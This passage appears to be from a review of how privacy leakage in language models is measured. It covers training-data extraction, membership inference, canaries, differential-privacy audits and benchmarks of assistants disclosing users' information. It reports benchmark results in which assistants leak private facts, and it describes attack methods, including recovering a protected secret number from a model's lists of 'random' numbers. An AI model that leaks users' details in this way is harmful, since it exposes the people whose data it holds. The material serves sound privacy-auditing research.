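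In the prefix test, the largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The email addresses it got right had an average overlap of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18 respectively. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two. Among items with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero in every language.

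The researchers also asked the models for people's email addresses, giving only their names. The models rarely succeeded, and about 80% of the correct answers were Gmail addresses, most of them similar to the person's name. The researchers' best evidence comes from repeating the tests on 16,826 items from outside the training data, which the models can't have memorised. Success rose with overlap in almost the same way.

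The study weakens earlier claims based on counting every correct email address as memorised. Subramani and colleagues did not control for cues, so some of their 42 addresses may have been guesses. But cues can't explain the whole difference between the studies, because even with cues, the largest multilingual model reproduced only about 1% of the email addresses, compared with nearly 20% for Pythia-6.9B. The studies also differed in their models, training data and selection of addresses.

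Luo and colleagues also used older models with at most 13 billion weights. Their prefix and name tests drew only one greedy output per prompt, and repeated sampling might have found more. Their method excludes any record that is both memorised and easy to guess. Guesswork is also a poor explanation for the long passages that ChatGPT produced in 2023, because the prompts contained nothing about the people whose details appeared in the output.

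### Whether a correct guess still does harm

A correct guess can still be a privacy failure. If a stranger gets Maria's phone number from a chatbot and calls her, it makes no difference to her whether the model memorised the number or guessed it. The added harm depends on what the stranger could have done without the model. Anyone who knows Maria's name could try maria.keller@gmail.com, so a model that suggests this address reveals little. But if the model completes her mobile number from her street name, it gives the stranger something he could not easily have worked out himself.

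The distinction matters more to the developer, because the two problems need different remedies. Removing the parents' list and retraining the model should stop it from reproducing a memorised number, but not from guessing an email address by combining a first name, a surname and a popular email provider. A useful test report would give the number of correct personal details the model produced, and how many of those it also produced when the prompt contained few clues.

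### Why exact-match filters miss near copies

A developer can try to block memorised text by comparing each output with the training data and stopping exact matches. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that stopped every exact copy above a set length, but the models still produced near copies with different spacing, misspellings or synonyms. The researchers found up to twice as many memorised passages when they counted close matches as well as exact ones, although they caution that a human reader might not accept every close match as a copy.

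In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely repeated sampling is to produce a near copy of training text. A near copy could differ from the original by up to five token insertions, deletions or substitutions in 50 tokens. They tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data.

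| How the test counts success | Exact copies only | Near copies included |
|---|---|---|
| The single greedy output matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| At least a 0.1% chance of a match per sample | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The usual test, shown in the top left cell, found less than a quarter of what the broadest test did. Rates stayed near zero for passages the model had not seen, so coincidence alone does not explain the broadest test's higher result.

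An exact-match test can miss passages that a model has memorised. Under the sampling settings used, Llama 2 70B had no chance of reproducing certain passages of *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but its chance of producing a near copy was as high as 86%. In one typical near copy, the only change was a space after a dash. The near-copy test caught 76 passages that the exact-match test missed for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, and 1,606 for the 70-billion-weight version.

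For personal data, the tester has to decide which differences between the model's output and the original matter. A filter that looks for "0151 555 0123" may let "0151-555-0123" through, although both reach the same phone. A number with one wrong digit differs just as little but reaches someone else. It could still help a persistent attacker, who would have only 99 alternatives to try if the number has 11 digits. Rules for medical notes have to be looser still, since a paraphrase can reveal a diagnosis without sharing any long phrase with the original.

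### Checking that a repair worked

After finding a leak, a developer may try to suppress it inside the model. Researchers often judge such repairs by whether the model now gives the correct data a lower probability. This can be misleading, because greedy decoding will still produce the correct next digit if its probability falls from 90% to 40% but remains the highest.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this measure in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, using three models they had trained on invented clinical notes. They weakened internal features that seemed linked to names, patient numbers, phone numbers or email addresses. Judged by probability alone, 17 of 36 attempts appeared to work. Only one passed when the correct tokens also had to fall in the model's ranking and the effect had to be at least five times that of a random change of the same size.

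A separate experiment in the same study found that all three models had clearly memorised email addresses but had largely not memorised phone numbers or patient numbers. Testers need to establish that a model reproduces the data before they try to suppress it, because otherwise they can't show that the repair stopped a leak. After the repair, they need to repeat the extraction test with many samples and with prompts that the repair team has not seen. They also need to check that the model still works, because in two of the failed attempts, accuracy on medical and general knowledge questions fell by 12 to 34 percentage points.

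## How can a tester tell whether a record was in the training data?

The employer in the earlier example drew his conclusion from how well the clinic's model predicted his employee's letter. Membership inference turns this reasoning into a test. The tester scores how well the model predicts a record, compares the score with a reference, and concludes that the record was in the training data if the difference passes a threshold.

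### Scoring a record

The score comes from the probability the model gives to each token. A token with a probability of one half adds 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10 bits. The total for the record is its log-perplexity. Training lowers this total for the texts the model learns from, so a low total suggests that the record was one of them.

A record that a model assigns a high probability may have been in the training data, or its text may be easy to predict. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Secret Sharer* that any decent English model should assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. A model would likewise assign a high probability to a referral letter full of stock phrases, even without having trained on the letter.

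The tester therefore needs a reference score. If the clinic fine-tuned an existing model, she can score the letter on both the original and the fine-tuned model and take the difference. Suppose the letter's total falls from 400 bits to 340 after fine-tuning, while the totals for similar letters that the clinic never used fall by about 20. The extra 40 bits are evidence that the letter was in the fine-tuning data. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) uses this before-and-after difference as its score.

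A model trained from scratch has no earlier version to compare it with. In the strongest attacks on such a model, the tester trains many reference models of the same design, each on a random half of a pool of records, so that about half of them are trained on any given record. The tester then checks whether the target model's score for a record looks more like the scores from the reference models trained on that record or the scores from the others.

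### Why false positives matter more than average accuracy

With a strict threshold, the attack misses many members (records that were in the training data), and with a loose one, it wrongly labels many non-members as members. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack identifies, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Suppose an employer tests 10,000 letters, of which 100 were in the clinic's training data.

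| | Cautious attack | Broad attack |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 10% | 60% |
| FPR | 0.1% | 40% |
| Average accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members | 55% | 60% |
| Members correctly identified | 10 | 60 |
| Non-members wrongly accused | about 10 | 3,960 |
| Share of accusations that are right | about 50% | 1.5% |

The broad attack has the better average accuracy, but its flags are nearly worthless as evidence that a patient's record was in the training data. The cautious attack's average accuracy is barely above chance, but half of the patients it flags were in the training data, which is a serious leak for the ten it identifies. Researchers therefore often report the TPR at an FPR of 1% or lower.

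Many evaluations also report the AUC, the probability that an attack scores a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Like average accuracy, the AUC can hide a small group of records that an attacker can identify with near certainty.

### How well the strongest attacks work

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested the reference-model attack by training more than 4,000 models on web text, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights each. They used 128 reference models per attack. When the target model trained on each text once, and on the amount of text that a standard rule recommends for its size, the attack beat chance, but its highest AUC was 0.699, and its AUC on the largest model was 0.553. The attack reached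 0.753 on one model after a single pass, but that model had trained on far less text than the rule recommends. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so adding more of them would not have made the attack strong.

Repetition made a bigger difference. A model that made one pass over its whole dataset had an AUC of 0.620, while the same design reached 0.744 after two passes over half the data. Another model went from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Developers repeat fine-tuning data more often, so it is at greater risk.

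The verdict on any one record was unstable, and training again with the texts in a different order could change it from "member" to "non-member". Of the 1,000 records with the highest membership scores, 713 were members, but an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts to extract even the easiest of these with 90% confidence. So a model can pass a word-for-word extraction test and still reveal something about who was in its data.

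A billion weights is small by current standards, but results on larger models are similar. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 less compute-intensive attacks on the open OLMo 2 models. The best AUC was 0.68, and scores stopped improving between 13 billion and 32 billion weights.

Membership is easier to infer in fine-tuned models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) presents a method that uses only the tokens where the model's first choice is wrong. If the record was in the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model tends to give the correct token a higher probability than the original model did. On GPT-2 fine-tuned with Wikipedia text, the method identified 66.3% of members at a 1% FPR, compared with 17.5% for the previous best method. GPT-2 is old and small, but the gap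 shows that testing with a weak attack can greatly understate a leak.

### Tests that detected the date and not the training

To measure how well an attack works, researchers need records whose membership they already know. Most developers keep their training data secret, so many researchers treated text from before a model's training cut-off as members and later text as non-members. According to Hayes and colleagues, studies that did this reported AUCs of around 0.8.

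The two groups differ in more than their membership. Suppose the "member" letters date from 2021 and discuss lockdown rules, while the "non-member" letters date from 2025 and mention a newly approved drug. A program that searches for the drug's name would separate them without querying the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *CheckMIABench* that such "blind" methods can do far better than the published attacks on the same test sets. A difference in topic causes the same problem. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched members and non-members, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, which is enough to make a useless attack look excellent.

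Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using open models whose developers published snapshots from the middle of training. Texts the model processed before a snapshot are members, and texts it processed afterwards are non-members. Both come from the same mixture, so the only systematic difference between them should be whether the snapshot was trained on them. This works only if the developer has also published the training data.

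*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) shows how to create matching non-members, meaning comparable records that were not in the training data, after a model has been trained. Web text contains many random strings, such as file fingerprints and cryptocurrency addresses, and more can be generated by the same rule. For each real string in a suspect dataset, the researchers generated 127 fakes and ranked all 128 by a measure of how familiar each was to the model. If the model was not trained on the dataset, the real string is equally likely to have any rank. If the real strings tend to rank among the most familiar, the model probably was trained on them.

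With 100 real strings per dataset, the test gave the right answer for all 31 combinations of model and training dataset, and gave no false positives in seven checks on unused data. Single strings gave only a weak signal, with an AUC of about 0.59 at best for a 12-billion-weight model on a general sample of its data. Because the test adds up many weak signals, a patients' forum could use it to find out whether a developer had trained on its archive, but not whether the training data included one patient's post. The test is also easy to get wrong, because fakes that differ from the real strings only in their use of capitals can produce false positives.

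### Testing without membership labels

*PerProb* (Liao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test meant to work without records known to be in the training data. The attacker trains a stand-in for the target model, then uses the same prompts to collect 1,000 texts from the stand-in and 1,000 from the original, untrained version. The attacker computes the target model's perplexity (a measure of surprise per token) and average log-probability on both sets. If these differ between the sets, Liao and colleagues take this as an indirect sign of memorisation. They repeated the test for four attackers, who trained the stand-in on similar data, with the target's own weights, on mostly unrelated data, or with part of the target's training data.

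The method suits a model whose training data nobody outside the company has seen, but its result is hard to interpret. A model that had only learned the style of film reviews would also score such texts differently, without having memorised any one review. Liao and colleagues conclude from tests on GPT-2 and two GPT-Neo models that larger models resist memorisation better. But when Hayes and colleagues kept the training set the same size, attacks succeeded more often on larger models. Their evidence is stronger because they knew which records were in the training set.

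*PerProb* also reports a separate experiment on models that sort text into categories. Two of the attackers achieved average F1 scores (which combine precision and the TPR) of 71% and 74%. That experiment used membership labels, so its scores don't show that the label-free method works.

### Canaries and exposure

A developer can create its own members and non-members before training begins. Carlini and colleagues introduced the standard way to do this with canaries. The tester picks a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, fills in the digits at random, and adds the sentence to the training data. After training, she scores the planted sentence and the alternatives that she might have planted but didn't, and sorts them from least to most surprising. The planted canary's place in this list is its rank, from which she calculates its exposure:

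exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted canary)

Nine digits allow a billion canaries, so a canary ranked first has an exposure of log₂ of a billion, or about 30 bits. If it ranks thousandth, the tester subtracts log₂ 1,000, or about 10, and gets about 20 bits. A canary in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1 bit, which is typical when the model has learned nothing about it. Each further bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when working down the list.

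In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, a small model trained on financial news gave the planted number, 281265017, a log-perplexity of 14.63 bits. The next most likely number differed by one digit and had a log-perplexity of 18.56 bits. But the model's most likely first digit was 0, so an ordinary user who typed the opening words would not have seen the planted number. Exposure measures what a patient attacker with access to the model's probabilities could find.

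Scoring a billion alternatives takes a lot of computing, so testers usually score a random sample. A canary that scores better than all 1,000 alternatives in a sample probably has an exposure of roughly 10 bits or more, but the sample can't show how much more. Carlini and colleagues estimated higher values by fitting a curve to the sampled scores and extrapolating.

They also tested Smart Compose, Google's sentence-completion feature for email, which was trained on messages from millions of users. They planted canaries between one and 10,000 times among a billion word sequences. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure. Even with 10,000 copies, exposure reached only about 10 bits, which puts the canary in roughly the top thousandth of possible phrases. That is far too low for their extraction method to recover it. A translation model trained on only 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorised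 its canary after four copies.

### Some canaries understate the leak

A low exposure is reassuring only if the canaries are at least as easy to memorise as the most vulnerable real records. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* that developers who plant random tokens systematically underestimate leakage. They built 1,000 canaries, each an ordinary piece of text followed by a single secret token, and compared ways of choosing the secret, including using a token that appears nowhere else in the training data.

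On the fine-tuned model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the attack identified 4.2% of planted canaries with random secrets and 49.6% of those with new tokens, at a 1% false positive rate. On Llama-3.2-1B, however, random secrets did better (44.2% against 28.2%). When Panda and colleagues switched to the pretraining objective, the rate for new tokens on the Qwen model fell to 13.2%.

A token invented for the test is a good probe of the worst case, but it would not appear in a patient's letter. As a compromise, Mitchell and colleagues at Google Research have a model write canaries in the style of the private data, at a setting that makes its word choices unusual. These canaries resemble real emails but contain nobody's information, so staff can read them freely. The researchers plant 3,000 in the training data and keep another 3,000 out as a control. They advise planting canaries in the run that produces the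 final model, so that the test covers the model people will use.

Testers also audit synthetic data, which is text that a fine-tuned model generates for others to use in place of the private originals. They train a second model on the synthetic text and check whether that model assigns higher probability to the planted canaries than to the controls. This can detect a leak even when no synthetic text resembles any canary.

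A tester can still learn little from canaries about any particular person's record. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of canaries in fine-tuning, cautions against treating its measurements as privacy guarantees for natural training records.

### Checking a differential-privacy claim

Differential privacy offers such a guarantee. In the usual method, the developer caps how far any one training example can move the weights at each step, and then adds random noise. A proof turns the cap and the noise into two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results, the training process M must satisfy

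P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

To connect this with membership inference, let S be all the trained models for which the attacker would say "this record was in the data". If D contains the record and D′ does not, the probability on the left is the attack's TPR and the one on the right is its FPR. The guarantee therefore requires, as *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) also states it, that

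TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The table shows what this permits when δ is negligible.

| ε | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An ε of 8 still limits how certain an attacker can be, but it rules out almost no attack at these false-positive rates.

Testers can also use the inequality in reverse, to calculate a minimum ε from an attack's results. If an attack achieves a TPR of 10% at an FPR of 0.1%, then e^ε must be at least 100, so ε must be at least ln 100, or about 4.6. A developer that claimed an ε of 2 would have made a mistake in its proof or its code.

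Sampling error weakens that conclusion. Suppose the rates came from 1,000 planted canaries and 1,000 controls, with 100 hits and one false alarm. If the trials are independent, these counts are compatible with a true FPR as high as about 0.56% and a true TPR as low as 8.2%. The tester can then claim only that ε is at least about 2.7, which still contradicts a claimed ε of 2 but no longer contradicts a claimed ε of 4.

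An audit can refute a privacy claim but can't confirm it, because a better attack might have found more leakage. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with a proven limit of ε = 4, planted half of their 1,000 canaries and made 100 guesses about which ones were in the data. Their best result with new-token canaries showed, with 95% confidence, that ε was at least 1.24. Random canaries gave a lower bound of 0.13. The gap between 1.24 and 4 could mean that the real leakage is below the proven limit or that the attack was too weak.

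This set-up could not have exposed a violation, because even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would have shown only that ε was at least 2.99, with 99% confidence. The audit also relied on training the model on each canary about 100 times. When the model was trained on each one about once, the lower bound on ε fell to zero.

### VaultGemma

Most developers that use differential privacy for language models apply it only to fine-tuning, which leaves the original web text unprotected. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion weights that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, using the same data mixture as its Gemma 2 models. The guarantee has ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so at a 0.1% FPR, no attack on a single protected item can have a TPR above about 0.74%.

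The guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person. If Maria Keller's number appears in several sequences, each counts separately, and under the general rule of differential privacy, the limit for k items together is k times ε. Two copies give an ε of 4, and seven give 14, which rules out practically nothing. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three, and copies on different websites would add to that. The actual leak may be far smaller than these limits, but the proof no longer rules out a large one.

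Google ran the prefix test on the finished model with about a million training samples and found no exact or near copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model had produced some. This is good evidence that ordinary extraction does not work on the model. Checking the ε of 2 would require a separate membership attack on known members and comparable non-members.

The protection made VaultGemma less useful. It answered 11.2% of TriviaQA's trivia questions correctly, compared with 39.8% for the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B. Google says it is about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that it was also less factual, with an average score of 43.2% on one of three sets of topics, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3. Privacy may not explain the whole difference, because VaultGemma used an older design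 and training recipe.

### Who can run these tests

Whether an outsider can run a test depends mostly on access to token probabilities and on whether someone prepared the training data.

| Test | What the tester needs | Action before training? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a suspected record | Token probabilities and comparable unseen records | No |
| Attack with reference models | The same, plus similar training data and a large computing budget | No |
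| *PerProb* | Token probabilities and a stand-in model to train | No |
| Random strings already in a dataset | Token probabilities and a copy of the suspect dataset | No |
| Canaries and exposure | A way to put text into the training data, then token probabilities | Yes |
| Differential-privacy audit with canaries | The same, with a random choice of which canaries to plant | Yes |

An outsider can run the first four on an open-weight model. Commercial chatbots usually don't show token probabilities, but Panda and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can sometimes recover them. Rossi and colleagues' random strings also allow a differential-privacy audit after training, but only if the auditor knows which strings were in the data. For a commercial model, that usually requires the developer's cooperation.

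Planting canaries is easiest for the developer. Outsiders can put marked text on a public website, or upload it through an ordinary account as *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) proposes, but they can't be sure the developer will collect it. If nobody plants canaries before training, the developer has to retrain the model with canaries to run the same test.

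## How do testers check what an assistant does with the information it is given?

Extraction and membership tests check for personal data in a model's weights, but an assistant can also leak information from the material it is given. The assistant that told a landlord about his tenant's depression, for example, had found the diagnosis in her inbox. To test for this kind of leak, testers need a rule for which details an assistant may pass on and to whom. Many start from contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004.

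### The five parameters

In Nissenbaum's theory, five parameters determine whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the sender passes the information on).

Suppose a woman asks her assistant to book a dentist's appointment. The assistant can read her email, which includes a letter about her penicillin allergy and several messages from her divorce lawyer.

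| Parameter | The allergy | The divorce |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user | The user |
| Sender | Her assistant | Her assistant |
| Recipient | The dental practice | The dental practice |
| Type of information | Health | Family and legal matters |
| Condition | The practice needs it to treat her safely and keeps it confidential | She discussed it with her lawyer in confidence, and the booking does not require it |
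| Appropriate? | Yes | No |

The two flows have the same subject, sender and recipient, so checking a list of trusted contacts would not distinguish them. A list of forbidden topics would not work either, because her lawyer may know about the divorce and her employer is usually not entitled to know about the allergy. If the practice wanted the allergy information for an advertiser's mailing list, the flow would become inappropriate even though only the condition had changed.

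### Turning norms into a test

The tester first writes down the norms for the task. She might decide that the practice needs four details (the woman's name, date of birth, phone number and allergy) and list six that the assistant should withhold, including the divorce and the date of a court hearing. If the hearing is on Tuesday, a good assistant will avoid Tuesday without saying why. Next she writes the user's request and builds simulated tools, such as a fake inbox, a fake calendar and an email function that delivers nothing. She records each tool call and message, and a grader, usually another language model, checks which of the ten details reached the practice.

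*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) automated the writing of such scenarios. Language models invented the user, the story and a record of 3 to 14 tool calls, with sensitive and useful details scattered among email signatures and calendar invitations. They also wrote a memory of five to ten facts from earlier conversations. The model under test then produces only the final action, such as sending an email. Every model starts from the same record, so the results are comparable. But the test can't detect leaks at earlier steps, such as an assistant typing "dentist near the divorce court" into a search engine.

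The tester needs one score for how much of the necessary information the assistant shares and another for how much of the rest it leaks. An assistant that passes on three of the four necessary details and one of the six others has shared 75% of what the task requires and leaked 17% of what it should have withheld. If it sends nothing, it gets a perfect leakage score of 0% but fails to book the woman's appointment, and if it forwards the whole inbox, it scores 100% on both measures.

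Tamber and colleagues' results show how much the second score matters. The researchers count a response as clean if it neither leaks sensitive information nor omits something the task needs. The table shows the rates before and after they added an instruction to protect privacy.

| Model | Leaks | Omits | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% → 14.5% | 18.3% → 17.5% | 63.2% → 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% → 22.8% | 10.8% → 16.5% | 57.9% → 64.4% |
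| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.1% → 18.6% | 36.8% → 35.6% | 44.9% → 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% → 30.3% | 36.1% → 32.6% | 37.3% → 47.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini leaked less than Claude Opus 4.7, but without the privacy instruction it left out necessary information more than three times as often. With the instruction, all four models leaked less, but Claude Opus 4.7 also left out more necessary information. These rates are higher than ordinary users should expect, because Tamber and colleagues kept only scenarios in which other models had already leaked.

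### From one secret to a hundred facts

The first benchmark of this kind was ConfAIde, from 2023. Its tasks ranged from rating how sensitive a fact is to summarising a meeting, and GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information 39% of the time. PrivacyLens followed in 2024 with simulated records of agents using tools, and showed that models that could state a privacy norm often broke it when they acted. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) points out that such tests typically involved very little information, perhaps one secret to protect and one fact to reveal. An assistant that remembers months of conversations must sort through far more.

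*CIMemories* gives the model a long memory of facts about an invented user. There are ten users, each with about 147 facts covering health, money, work, legal trouble and relationships. Each user also has about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease, and a fact that is necessary for one task may be inappropriate to share in another. For each task, the model receives the user's whole memory and writes a message to the recipient.

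The violation score is the share of facts that the model reveals at least once in a task where it should not. Testers run each task five times, and the published averages imply that a typical fact is off limits in about 26 tasks, so it has about 130 chances to leak. GPT-5 scored 25.1%. If all the chances were equal and independent, a leak rate of about 0.2% per fact per message would produce that score. The real leaks are probably less evenly spread, but the score still doesn't mean that a quarter of messages leak.

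The score measures how violations accumulate for a regular user over time. With one run per task, GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and further runs raised them to 25.1%. The model leaked different facts on different runs of the same prompt, so a tester who ran each task once would have missed more than half of the leaks.

The second score, completeness, is the average share of necessary facts that the model includes. GPT-4o had the fewest violations (14.8%) and the lowest completeness (44.0%). Qwen-3 32B reached 57.6% completeness with 69.1% violations. Models often chose the right subject but shared too much detail about it. In stranger cases, one message told a landlord that the user's nursing licence was suspended, and another gave a financial aid office the date a doctor had increased the user's blood pressure medication.

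These scores probably understate the leaks, because Mireshghallah and colleagues told the grader to count a fact only if the message stated all of it explicitly. A message that said "I've had trouble with my nursing licence" would not count if the memory also contained the date of the suspension. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also reports that many of the memories make sense only alongside others, and that much of the released dataset lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

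Researchers still use the benchmark to compare versions of a model. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used it to show that harmless fine-tuning can make a model worse at deciding which memories to share. In one example, a model fine-tuned to be more helpful brought up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that fine-tunes a model therefore can't rely on the original developer's privacy scores.

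### Harmless records that reveal something together

*CIMemories* stores each sensitive fact in the memory as a sentence, but a real assistant may instead infer one by combining several records. Suppose a user mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another, and later pastes in a public directory showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. None of these records reveals much alone. Months later, the user asks for a packing list, and the assistant writes that it is for his counselling session at that clinic on that date.

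In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built MemJoin, a benchmark of 288 such cases. They tested six memory systems (software that decides what an assistant stores and later retrieves) and had the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, write the answers. A case counted as disclosed if at least two of three answers linked the user to the service, the place and the date. This happened in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases with the memory systems, compared with 22.9% when the model received the complete conversations.

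LangMem had the lowest figure, but mostly because it lost information. The service, place and date all reached the model in only 60.2% of its trials. In those trials, 13.8% of the answers disclosed the full secret, almost the same as the 14.4% for A-Mem, which always supplied all three details and had the worst overall score. A tester who looked only at the answers would have wrongly credited LangMem's low figure to the model withholding the secret.

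Checking the stored records for sensitive words isn't enough. Yang and colleagues replaced the names and identifiers that linked records to one another. In 207 cases where the service, place and date were still visible, disclosure with the MemGPT memory system fell from 15.0% to 1.9%, so the danger came largely from the links between the records.

MemJoin shows less clearly how much such protection reduces the model's usefulness. The model completed only 13.5% to 20.1% of the tasks with a memory system, and 12.8% with no history. In 84 of the 288 cases, an answer must also leave out unrelated personal details to count as completing the task, so the completion and privacy scores partly measure the same thing. The difference was clearer in helpfulness, which was about 1.7 to 1.8 with memory and 0.94 without, on a scale from 0 to 3. Yang and colleagues also tested other models with 3 to 31 billion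 weights, and all of them disclosed some secrets. They did not test the largest commercial models.

### Leaks that a grader cannot read

All these benchmarks rely on a grader that reads the assistant's words. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested whether a secret can leak without appearing in the text. They gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to protect it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then asked for harmless things, such as a list of 20 random two-digit numbers.

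A model protecting a secret number tends to avoid writing it. Claude Opus 4.6 produced its two-digit secret only about 37% as often as chance would predict. A single list doesn't reveal the secret, but the researchers trained a small model to recognise the patterns across many lists written with known secrets. In the best set-up for each model tested, the small model recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the eight models tested showed no leakage for secrets of four or more digits.

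Stronger warnings could make the leak worse. The attack on Claude Opus 4.6 did no better than chance when the model was given a one-line instruction to keep the number private, but got 64% of the digits right when the model was given a long confidentiality policy.

This attack works only if the attacker knows how long the secret is, the instructions single it out, and the requests produce many numbers. Open-ended writing revealed almost nothing about the secret, so a bank PIN in the woman's files would probably not leak through her assistant's email to the dentist.

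In a second experiment, closer to ordinary use, Fairoze and colleagues tried to tell from Claude Opus 4.6's routine messages whether its memory contained a particular fact, such as a health condition. A grader that looked for the fact in the text detected 8.2% of the facts that were present, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. The trained attacker detected 14.0% at the same false-alarm rate. At its normal setting it detected 63.8%, but it also raised a false alarm for about 32% of absent facts. A single message would therefore be poor evidence about anyone, and the experiment covered only one invented user. Still, it shows that information may have leaked even when a text grader finds nothing.

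### Who decides what is appropriate?

Contextual integrity explains why norms matter but does not list them. The allergy and the divorce are easy cases, but antidepressants are harder. They can matter for dental treatment, yet some patients would want to decide for themselves whether to mention them.

Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 label the facts in *CIMemories*. It judged each fact ten times in each of three roles based on surveys of public attitudes: someone strict about privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. They kept a label only when all the answers agreed, which left an average of about 56 of a user's 147 facts unscored in each task. The benchmark therefore tests fairly clear violations and provides little evidence about cases like the antidepressants. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, so it may have benefited from an answer key that reflected its own judgement.

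Human ratings also have limits, because they reflect the norms the raters apply. The five raters in *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025) all lived in the United States, worked or studied at universities, and were told to apply US legal and social norms. A model could score well on that test and still misjudge what a patient in Japan or Nigeria expects.

Tamber and colleagues recruited a larger group, 599 people from an online research platform. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer about leaks 78.4% of the time and about omissions 75.8% of the time. These figures look similar, but people can agree by chance, especially when one answer is much more common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

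κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Question | Observed agreement | Approximate chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the response leak sensitive information? | 78.4% | 51% | 0.558 |
| Does it omit something the task needs? | 75.8% | 72% | 0.120 |

Annotators marked only 16.5% of responses as omitting something, so two people who usually answered "no" would agree most of the time by chance. The annotators also saw only two responses, not the emails and files the responses were based on, so they could easily miss a detail that both left out. The omission scores for any model are therefore less reliable than the leak scores.

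### How far grading models can replace people

Grading models disagree too. On the same benchmark, Tamber and colleagues compared four of them in pairs and found an average kappa of 0.47 for leaks and 0.25 for omissions. The averages rose to 0.71 and 0.44 when the graders could read human annotations of other responses to the same scenario. Graders can agree and still be wrong, since they may share a bias. The researchers carefully labelled 30 scenarios themselves to check this. Measured against those labels, graders that saw annotations only of the competing response reached 0.54 for leaks, compared with 0.62 for a majority vote of the annotators.

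Graders do much better when someone has already defined what counts as a leak. *AgentCIScope* (2026) gave each task explicit privacy rules, and its grader agreed with human annotators on 95.5% of 157 protected details and on 92% of 50 whole tasks. The grader mainly had to check whether a listed detail had appeared, rather than decide, for example, whether a dentist should know about a patient's antidepressants.

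*CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark for workplace assistants, reports that its grader agreed with the majority human judgment in 88% of instances. In 38 of the 43 disagreements, the grader missed a use of sensitive information that people had noticed. The benchmark's leak rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

Measuring how much an answer reveals is harder still. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) had eight annotators rate what an output disclosed for certain, by inference and through stereotypes. On ten shared items, pairs of annotators agreed on each rating 57% to 66% of the time, but on all three only 39.5%. Its grading models matched human labels 82% to 87% of the time, but on different items and only for the inference rating, so this does not show that the models were more consistent than people.

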